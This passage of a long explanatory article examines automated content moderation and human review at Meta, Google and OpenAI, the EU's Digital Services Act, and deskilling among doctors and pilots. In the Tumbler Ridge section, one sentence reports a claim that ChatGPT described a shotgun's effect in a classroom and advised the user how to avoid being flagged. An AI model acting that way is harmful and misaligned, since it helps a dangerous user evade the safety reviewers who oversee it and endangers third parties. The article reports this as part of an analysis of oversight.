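Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts that the newspaper raised. If so, the cases are not evidence that language models make worse decisions, but Meta's explanation does not account for why the appeals failed. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals. Like YouTube's appeals, these complaints cannot show how often bans are wrong, but they show that some users could not get an obvious mistake corrected.

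In October 2025, before Meta announced its plan, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram were breaching the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Their appeals systems did not appear to let users provide explanations or supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied any breach and said it had changed its appeals process since the law took effect, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's global annual turnover.

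Assigning more people to appeals would not fix that problem. If a user like Rodney has no way to say that hackers took over her account, a human reviewer may see only the prohibited material and uphold the ban.

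## Facebook and Instagram removals repeated by software

The Oversight Board, an independent body of human rights experts, reviews Facebook and Instagram decisions after a user has exhausted Meta's appeals process. Meta must follow the board's ruling on a post but not its recommendations. In a Brazilian case, software removed a health post that the rules allowed. In a Colombian case, a person misjudged a drawing, and software then removed copies of it across Facebook.

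### The breast cancer post

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered nipples, with short descriptions in Portuguese. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post. The user appealed to Facebook, as Meta was then called, but the company restored the post only in December, after the Oversight Board had taken the case. According to the Board's January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the removal was entirely automatic, and possibly nobody looked at the appeal either.

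Facebook asked the Board to drop the case because it had restored the post. It also argued that only the outcome mattered, regardless of whether software or a person had made the decision. The Board disagreed. The campaign had ended by the time the post returned, so restoring it could not undo the harm.

Facebook's rules banned uncovered female nipples but expressly allowed them for breast cancer awareness. Instagram's shorter guidelines, which the company quoted to the user, did not mention that exception, so the Board found the rules unclear. The Board also found the removal disproportionate because removing the post suppressed useful health information for no reason. It added that inaccurate enforcement of a rule that treats male and female nipples differently is likely to affect women most.

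The Board accepted that platforms need software to find violations, and that child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent may justify automatic removal. It objected to relying solely on software that understands context poorly. It asked Facebook to detect text in images better, tell users when software had removed their post, and let them appeal automated nudity removals to a person. It also recommended continuous audits of a representative sample of automated removals, which would catch mistakes that nobody appealed.

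The Board thought the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in the image. Meta disputed this, saying that people also write "breast cancer" on banned images to evade removal, so the software could not let through everything with those words. Genuine awareness posts were also rare compared with banned nudity, so the software had few examples to learn from.

Such mistakes are also hard to see in overall results because they are rare. Meta says it typically automates removals only when the software is at least as accurate as its reviewers. Suppose 10,000 nude images include ten awareness posts, and the rest break the rules. Software that removes all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time but wrong about every awareness post. A reviewer who recognises all ten but lets 20 banned images through is right 99.8% of the time, so the software would pass Meta's test.

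Meta improved the software's recognition of breast cancer posts in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 more items (about 83 a day) that the software would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. The figure does not measure how many of these items the reviewers allowed, or how many awareness posts the software still removed.

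Meta repeated the mistake when it removed a video about breast self-examination nine years after a user posted it in 2014. It restored the video once the Oversight Board asked. The Board's *Breast Self-Exam* records that Meta had by then declined the recommendation on human appeals. Meta said it already did the recommended audits but published nothing to show this.

### The cartoon in the bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later, although it had only three views and nobody had reported it.

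The cartoon matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank, a collection of images and videos that reviewers have already judged. Software converts each image or video into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and can look for matches in new uploads or old posts. When it finds a match, it deletes the post, adds a warning screen or leaves the post alone, depending on the bank's settings.

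Matching software applies an earlier decision to new copies of an image without considering what the new post means. This removes copies of child abuse images quickly and spares reviewers from seeing them again, but it can also repeat a reviewer's mistake. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon of police in Colombia to a bank of images related to criminal organisations, which led the software to remove copies of it.

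Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, so either two reviewers made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. Two reviewers who know little about Colombian politics could easily agree on the wrong answer. Meta has since put more money into this two-reviewer system, according to its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

215 users appealed removals of the cartoon, and 210 of them (98%) won. The user whose case reached the Board was presumably among the other five, because Meta rejected that appeal, citing a different rule about incitement to violence. Meta did not let the Board publish the total number of removals. If about 3% of users appealed, as on YouTube in 2020, there would have been roughly 7,000 removals.

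Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank, so the software kept removing other copies. Around the time the software removed the Colombian user's post, Meta's automatic alert for banked images with many successful appeals notified an engineering team. When the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the image, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for reviewing it. Meta did not say when it would otherwise have acted.

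Reviewers on appeal were already right in 98% of these cases, so improving their accuracy would have made little difference. Meta needed a person with the authority to remove the image from the bank and a deadline for doing it.

### When appeals should withdraw an image

The Board asked Meta to recheck banked images that users often appeal successfully, to set time limits for these checks, and to publish error rates. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that Meta expected more of its teams to adopt. The breaker pauses a banked image after a few successful appeals, if a high enough share of appeals succeed, until staff review the image again. For some established banks, staff already pick out heavily appealed images within 48 hours. Meta refused to publish the banks' error rates because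 it thought they would be confusing without context.

Meta did not say how many successful appeals it takes to pause an image. The table compares three possible rules, on the assumption that users appeal 3% of removals and that reviewers grant 70% of appeals if the image was wrongly banked and 10% if it was correctly banked.

| Pause the image if | Removals before the rule can apply | Chance of pausing a wrongly banked image | Chance of pausing a correctly banked image |
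|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of the first 3 appeals succeed | about 100 | 78% | 2.8% |
| 5 of the first 10 succeed | about 330 | 95% | 0.16% |
| 10 of the first 20 succeed | about 670 | 98% | under 0.001% |

Waiting for more appeals makes the rule more reliable but lets the software remove more posts in the meantime. Since 98% of the cartoon's 215 appeals succeeded, any of the three rules would almost certainly have paused its automatic removal by the twentieth appeal. The quickest rule might suit political drawings. For child abuse images, even a brief pause could do serious harm, so Meta might keep blocking the image while a person urgently rechecks it.

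When software searches old posts, it may remove every existing copy of an image before anyone appeals. Staff who withdraw the image from the bank therefore also need to restore the copies and cancel any penalties, as Meta did for the cartoon after the Board took the case. They should also correct the reviewer's original label, because Meta's classifiers learn from reviewers' labels and may otherwise learn to remove similar drawings that are not in any bank.

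Meta also takes part in a shared database of hashes of terrorist material. If companies automatically remove posts that match it, one wrong entry could take an image off several platforms. CDT (2022), a digital rights group, could not tell whether Meta's own banks include the shared hashes.

### Missing entries and lowered thresholds

A bank can also lack an image it should contain. In one case, an Instagram account posted an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure. A user reported it, but Meta automatically closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the user's appeal, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024).

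Meta had banked a similar image of an American public figure because of press coverage, but the Indian case had no such coverage. Meta banked the Indian image only after the Oversight Board asked about it. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Board's 2024 paper, points out that many victims are not public figures. Victims whose images are not banked have to find and report every copy themselves.

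After the Israel-Gaza conflict began in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence threshold at which its software removed posts from the region under four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. The software then caught more violations but also removed many harmless posts. In one case, it removed footage of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier's score and without human review.

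Someone who reviews posts one at a time can reverse mistakes like this but cannot change the threshold that causes them. Before lowering a threshold, Meta could have reviewers check a sample of the additional posts it would remove. After the change, staff would need to restore the harmless posts it had removed.

### The conditions for judging context

In the cartoon case, the Board suggested that reviewers might need more colleagues, more training and more time per item. Meta received over seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024. Spending one minute on each would take about 117,000 hours, a month's work for over 700 full-time reviewers. One minute is very little time to work out whether a post from an unfamiliar country is satire, and spending five minutes on each would require over 3,600 reviewers.

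At the Board's suggestion, Meta lets users explain themselves when they appeal. Eight in ten of those who appealed in February 2024 did so. Of these, one in three said the post was a joke and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. A reviewer can use these explanations to interpret an ambiguous post, although people who post real hate speech can also claim to be joking.

Reviewers also need to know the language and the culture. Meta left up a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves. A reviewer had to recognise the flag and understand the wordplay to see that the post encouraged transgender people to kill themselves. The Board blamed Meta's automated systems for missing these clues, but a reviewer working from a literal translation could miss them too. The Board has also warned companies against evaluating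 new language models mainly in English, because the results may not hold in languages such as Amharic.

Detailed rules can make decisions more consistent without making them sensible. In a dispute over protests in Russia, a supporter of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". Meta removed the comment because its bullying policy counted "cowardly" as a negative claim about someone's character. The Board found that the removal might be correct under a strict reading of the policy but ignored the context. Reviewers need a way to escalate such cases and ask whether the rule should apply.

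More human checks would also expose reviewers to more violent and sexual material, and the Board said that carrying out its 2021 recommendations should not harm moderators' health during the pandemic. Auditing a sample of automatic matches would expose fewer people to disturbing images than checking every match by hand.

### Complaints under Article 20(6)

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to handle users' complaints about moderation. Under Article 20(6), "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise decisions on these complaints, which can't be made solely by automated means. The rule covers only complaints, so software can still make the initial removal without human involvement.

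The rule's obvious meaning is that a person must examine each complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal commentary site, argues that the word "supervision" may only require staff to oversee the process. Software could then draft or make most decisions while people checked a sample and had the power to change them. Rejecting an appeal by software alone, as happened with the one about Al-Shifa Hospital, would break the rule on the first reading but might comply on the second, though only if qualified staff were effectively supervising the software.

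The two readings would require very different numbers of staff. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by February 2026 users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* (Enarsson, 2025) concludes that EU rules effectively require a mix of automation and human oversight, because they demand both speed and attention to context.

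### What the dispute bodies have found

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to one of eleven certified bodies outside the platforms. This is currently free for users, and the platform pays regardless of who wins. The largest recent figures come from Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which received 43,000 disputes between April and September 2026, over 19,000 of them eligible. It reversed around 75% of the decisions it reviewed, with rates of 93% for YouTube, 77% for TikTok and 75% for Instagram, according to Anews' *Social media platforms fail to remove reported scams, EU report finds* (2026).

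The rate was 59% in the year to March 2026. The rise since then does not necessarily mean that platforms got worse, because reversal rates vary with the type of dispute. In that year the centre reversed 52% of removals, 63% of decisions to leave reported posts up, and 35% of the few account suspensions it could examine, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). A larger share of complaints about scams left online, for instance, could raise the overall rate.

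The 59% also excludes the 72% of the centre's decisions that went to the user by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed material. Including them would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but a default ruling is not evidence that the platform had misjudged the post. For suspended accounts, the centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes and could review the material in fewer than 150.

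User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a full legal review. Its own staff helped write the article that reports these figures (Eder, Russo and colleagues, *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*). Like other appeal figures, they cover only cases that users chose to pursue. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that dispute bodies' fees now reward quantity over quality. Because users choose where to take their complaints, a body that earns more by handling more disputes may have a reason to favour them.

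Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions. User Rights reports that what TikTok eventually did with the disputed material matched User Rights' conclusions in nearly 90% of cases. For Meta's platforms, the figure was around 13%. A platform may also comply too late. Appeals Centre Europe takes an average of 65 days to decide, about as long as the Brazilian breast cancer post was offline. In December 2025 a Czech photographer asked the centre to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude, in which the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules required. The centre ruled for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

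## Google and OpenAI deciding whether to report a user to the police

Meta has promised to keep people in charge of reports to law enforcement, even as software takes over much of its other moderation. People also made that decision at Google and OpenAI in two cases that went wrong. In 2021 Google wrongly reported a father who had photographed his son's infection. In 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence but did not report her to the police. Eight months later she killed eight people.

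### The father's photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis looked swollen and photographed it to track the problem. A nurse asked for pictures so a doctor could review them before a video appointment the next morning. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the infection. But the father's Android phone had backed up the photographs to Google's servers, and two days after he took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content". The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identifies him only as Mark.

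Google looks for child abuse images by comparing uploads with hashes of known images, as Meta does with its banks, and by running a classifier to detect ones nobody has identified before. About 90% of the images Google reports match known ones, according to Jasper (2022), in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*. Mark's were new, so the classifier flagged them and a reviewer had to confirm that they met the legal definition of abuse material. Once a reviewer confirms this, US law requires Google to report the images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house that can pass cases to the police.

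Within a week, San Francisco police had served a warrant for Mark's searches, location history, messages, photographs and videos. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked, presumably because Google had provided both and shut them down. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that arrived ten months later.

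He had already appealed to Google once, explaining the infection, and Google had refused without giving a reason. He appealed again with the police report, and Google refused again. Something similar happened to a father in Houston, whom a detective cleared after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Neither man got his account back, though one recovered some of the data Google had given the police, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*.

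### What Google's reviewer could know

The reporter who saw Mark's photographs thought the decision to flag them was understandable, because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals and the reviewer could not see why Mark had taken them. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about crimes involving child abuse material, agreed with the police that medical photographs do not qualify, partly because their purpose is not sexual. Mark's wife had sent the pictures from her iPhone through the health provider's own messaging system, so Google probably had no record of the exchange that explained them.

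Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said reviewers had not detected a rash or redness. The company had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would know which conditions might appear in medical photographs. But Mark had noticed swelling, which is hard to judge in a child one has never seen. When Google searched the rest of the account, it found a video, made six months earlier, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember it but thought he had probably been recording a happy morning with his wife and son. A reviewer who already suspected abuse may have seen the video as confirmation.

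The rejected appeals are harder to excuse than the first review. By then Google had Mark's explanation, and later the conclusion of an investigator with access to the whole account. A reviewer who upholds the software's flag despite such evidence may be making a commission error. The police report did not settle whether Mark had broken Google's rules, because a company can forbid legal images, but Google never told him what he would have to show to win an appeal.

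In October 2022 Jasper promised that users could support their appeals with documents from the police or independent professionals. Mark had already sent a police report, so the change helps only if reviewers give such documents weight. A mother in Colorado, whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked, waited four months to get her account back. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023) reports that Google restored it after The New York Times asked about it. Another mother had tried for more than a month to recover her account and got it back a day after a reporter inquired, according to NZ Herald.

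Published totals can hide these mistakes. The clearing house's count of more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" in 2021 included the sons of both fathers. It received 29.3 million reports that year, and its 40 analysts focus on images they have not seen before, which is a sensible way to find children who are still in danger. But new images are also the ones that depend on a classifier and a reviewer's judgement, so some of the reports most likely to be wrong get the most attention.

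### OpenAI's decision in June 2025

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account for human review. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

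The company said a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Its stated reasons for caution were users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family.

OpenAI has worded the standard in different ways. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Planning is harder to establish than risk, because a person can be dangerous without writing down a plan. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes another company statement that refers to "an imminent threat". Two conscientious reviewers could disagree about whether the same chats met such a standard, especially about what counts as "imminent".

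People suing OpenAI say that members of its safety team judged the chats a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that executives responsible for public and political relations influenced the decision not to. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called these claims false, according to Dnews' *OpenAI*, a Greek summary of reporting by the Journal. If the plaintiffs are right, escalation moved the decision to people with more authority but not necessarily more expertise in judging threats.

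### The attack and OpenAI's changes

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had got around its ban by opening a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

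In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria with outside experts several months earlier. Under the looser criteria, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company contacts the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June. The chats were the same, so the looser criteria explain the different decision, although knowing the outcome also makes it easier to be sure about a referral. If staff had rechecked old bans when they loosened the criteria, they might have referred this account to the police before the attack.

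OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the current process. Trained reviewers assess each flagged conversation in context and pass the most serious cases to a deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. The standard is still an "imminent and credible risk", so much of the change is in how staff interpret it. Outsiders can't tell from the wording how many more people OpenAI now reports.

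The same month, Tumbler RidgeLines published a letter to the town from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge*. Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

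### Would a report have prevented the attack?

Nobody can know whether a report from OpenAI would have changed what happened eight months later. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They had also come after she started a fire while on drugs, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). A report might have led police to remove the guns for longer, to visit once more, or to do nothing that had a lasting effect.

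OpenAI has told a court that the Tumbler Ridge shooter sent more than 10,000 messages, none of which mentioned the school, and that she used the account much less from November. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her on how to avoid being flagged, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a conversation can be about a classroom without mentioning a particular school.

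A report could still have been useful, because the police already knew about the guns and the mental health visits and would have been better placed to judge the danger if they had also known about the chats. No one has shown that OpenAI, which had the chats, knew that history.

### What a lower threshold would cost

OpenAI's software and employees noticed the chats in June, so detection worked. The disagreement was about how much suspicion should be required before calling the police. This threshold is the criterion, c, in signal detection theory.

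An invented example shows what happens when a company moves that threshold. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 20 of them belong to people who will attack someone unless somebody intervenes. Suppose also the reviewers are fairly good at telling these people from the rest, with a d′ of 2.

| Threshold for calling the police (invented figures) | Dangerous users reported, out of 20 | Harmless users reported, out of 9,980 | Share of reports about a dangerous user |
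|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (c = 2) | 3 | 13 | 19% |
| Middle (c = 1) | 10 | 227 | 4% |
| Low (c = 0) | 17 | 1,583 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from strict to middle means reporting seven more dangerous users and 214 more harmless ones, or about 30 harmless users for each dangerous one. Lowering it from middle to low also adds seven dangerous users, but with about 200 harmless users for each. Someone could therefore support the first change and oppose the second. Future attackers may also be much rarer among flagged users than one in 500, in which case all three thresholds would report more harmless users for each dangerous one.

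The police might not stop an attack even if a company reports the dangerous user. A police force that received 1,600 reports a year, 99% of them about harmless people, might start to treat the reports as routine, as the NTSB feared controllers near Washington had done with conflict alerts.

Giving reviewers more information would help more than lowering the threshold for reporting. If their d′ rose from 2 to 3, they could report 17 of the 20 dangerous users while still reporting only 227 harmless ones. Knowing that police had once removed guns from a user's home might help them distinguish the two groups. But giving a company access to police records would create its own privacy problem, so it may be better for the company to make a limited referral and for a police specialist to combine its evidence with the police records.

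### Privacy and safety

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues against lower reporting thresholds. He warns that requiring companies to report what users write in private would encourage the companies to monitor users more closely. The same logic would presumably apply to emails, text messages and stored documents. Geist thinks reporting would have been better in hindsight, but that OpenAI should be judged on its process and whether the company followed it.

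Mark's case supports Geist's concern about innocent users, since one mistaken report gave the police years of private material. A visit from armed officers could also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. If users expect a chatbot company to call the police, some with violent thoughts may stop writing about them, including people who would have accepted help.

British Columbia points out that OpenAI had already looked at the chats and held the user's name, email address and approximate location. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, though it did not have to, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Telling the police would have intruded further on the user's privacy, but a ban does little to protect people outside ChatGPT and can stop the company from monitoring someone it considers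 dangerous.

Neither the privacy argument nor the safety argument sets a threshold for reporting a user by itself. Privacy matters less as the evidence of an attack gets stronger, and the safety argument weakens as more of the people reported turn out to be harmless. People on both sides could agree to call the police in a clear case and still disagree about Van Rootselaar's chats in June.

### The duty to warn

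In its 1976 Tarasoff ruling, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. In October 2026 a victim's husband argued that OpenAI had a similar duty. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

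The comparison is partly valid, because people confide in chatbots much as they might in a therapist, and OpenAI employs people to decide whether their messages are dangerous. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask what he meant, while OpenAI's reviewers were reading a stranger's words, which might have been fiction, a game or a joke. Tarasoff also concerned a threat to a particular woman, whereas OpenAI says Van Rootselaar's messages never mentioned the school.

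Even if the court finds that the therapists' rule does not apply, a legislature could create a separate duty for AI companies. Google's duty to report child abuse images is a partial precedent, and OpenAI reports such images to the same clearing house. However, a description of violence often isn't itself evidence of a crime, as an image of abuse can be, so a duty to report threats would require reviewers to predict what someone will do.

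### The lawsuits up to December 2026

OpenAI and Altman faced 37 claims in California by early September 2026 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed the latest 30 on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases so that British Columbia's courts could hear them, because they involve the province's policing, mental health care, gun rules and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

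British Columbia filed its own suit in California later that month. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner had also ordered OpenAI to hand over documents, and the company asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

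In November OpenAI asked the federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss the suits, which by then numbered 41. It denied that it had a duty to alert the police and argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with chatbots. It also argued that ChatGPT is a service, so the law on defective products does not apply to it.

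OpenAI wanted the full chat history sealed, arguing that releasing it could harm the RCMP's investigation. On 3 December Corley refused to seal most of it, noting that no Canadian authority had formally asked her to. She let the parties redact weapon-making instructions and one name, and ordered them to file largely unredacted complaints on 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). A hearing on whether the cases belong in British Columbia was due on 17 December. The chats will let people outside OpenAI judge for the first time whether it should have called the police, which these rulings don't decide.

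### Who should set the threshold

Sharma argues for public accountability because "big tech has been left to regulate itself" for too long. Eby has called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. Geist wants companies to first publish their standards and how many reports they make each year. The government would then set uniform requirements if those standards proved too strict.

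A legislature should set the threshold for reporting a user to the police, because it determines how many innocent people the police will investigate for each dangerous one they find. The people affected can vote out a government but have no say in OpenAI's referral criteria. The law could define how serious, likely and imminent a threat must be, and include worked examples so that reviewers at different companies apply it consistently.

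Trained reviewers would still have to judge individual cases, with clinicians or threat specialists helping on the difficult ones. Staff who manage the company's public image should have no part in the decision. A reviewer who disagrees with a decision not to report a user to the police should be able to ask for a second opinion from someone outside the chain of command.

To look for missed threats, a regulator could audit a random sample of the cases that reviewers chose not to refer, under the same confidentiality rules as the reviewers. It could also require the police to tell companies when a report proves unfounded, and require the companies to then reconsider their decision about the account. In Mark's case, the investigator said he could do nothing more, and Mark had to give Google the police report himself.

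## The skills of a supervisor and how they are kept

A legislature can set the threshold for reporting a user to the police, but a reviewer still has to judge each case. The skills she needs may fade while software does most of the work. Researchers have looked for this loss of skill in doctors and airline pilots, and have tested several ways to prevent it or make up for it.

### Six skills

| Skill | What it consists of | Example |
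|---|---|---|
| Judging the case without the software | Reaching a sound decision from the evidence alone | A radiologist finds a cancer that the AI left unmarked |
| Knowing how this system fails | Knowing which cases it gets wrong and what information it lacks | A pilot knows that MCAS works only with the flaps retracted |
| Calibrated trust | Relying on the system as much as its accuracy on that kind of case justifies | A clinical officer follows a sound red alert and rejects an unsafe one |
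| Sustained attention | Continuing to check when nothing has gone wrong for a long time | A monitoring pilot notices that the aircraft is climbing too steeply |
| Recognising an unforeseen case | Noticing that the rules or the software's categories do not fit | A reviewer realises that a father took an explicit photograph for a doctor |
| Overriding and escalating | Knowing how to stop or correct the system, and being willing to do it | A medical director reverses a refusal that the software proposed |

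General courses on AI teach little about how a particular system fails. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice.

A supervisor who knows how accurate she and the software are can work out which is more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose a content moderator and her software each choose between the same two answers for every post, and make mistakes independently. If the software is right about 95% of posts and she is right about 85%, the software will be right in 77% of their disagreements. But if the software is right about only 70% of sarcastic posts and she is still right about 85%, she will be right in 71% of the disagreements about those. She can take the kind of post into account in this way only if someone has measured the software's accuracy on each kind.

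Nobody has such figures for cases the rules don't cover. The supervisor has to notice that a case is unusual and escalate it, even if the software reports high confidence. Her employer also affects whether she does this, since few people will keep overriding a system if doing so hurts their performance reviews.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as she works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors who had become used to this software did worse without it.

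Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021. From then on, it was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the introduction, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after it, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

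Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk called the result a surprise and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame. But the study was observational, and the centres' work had changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 74% more colonoscopies in the second period than in the first. The doctors may have hurried as a result, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel.

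Differences between patients are a less likely explanation, because the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjustment for age and sex. Chance may have contributed. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as would happen if their early results had been unusually good. Sánchez also suggests seasonal variation as a possible cause. The number of advanced, more dangerous adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, but the study was too small to show whether doctors missed more of them.

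A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured the percentage of patients with at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more, so the results are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

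| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, all experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of detection ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. This excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a modest fall. The inexperienced doctors appeared to improve after they stopped using AI, but this gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest initial detection rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the final period, which raised the group's average.

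The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had got into the habit of relying on the software but could still find adenomas without it. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. But doctors can improve a good deal in three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Improvement could also have hidden a loss among the Norwegians, who were inexperienced.

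AI may help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees taught with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those taught conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

In the second period of the Polish study, doctors did better with AI (25.3%) than without it (22.4%), but no better than they had before AI was introduced. Randomised trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI, as MASAI did, may therefore exaggerate how much it improves detection.

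### What airline pilots forget

Pilots keep some skills far better than others. In a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 16 working airline pilots who had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014).

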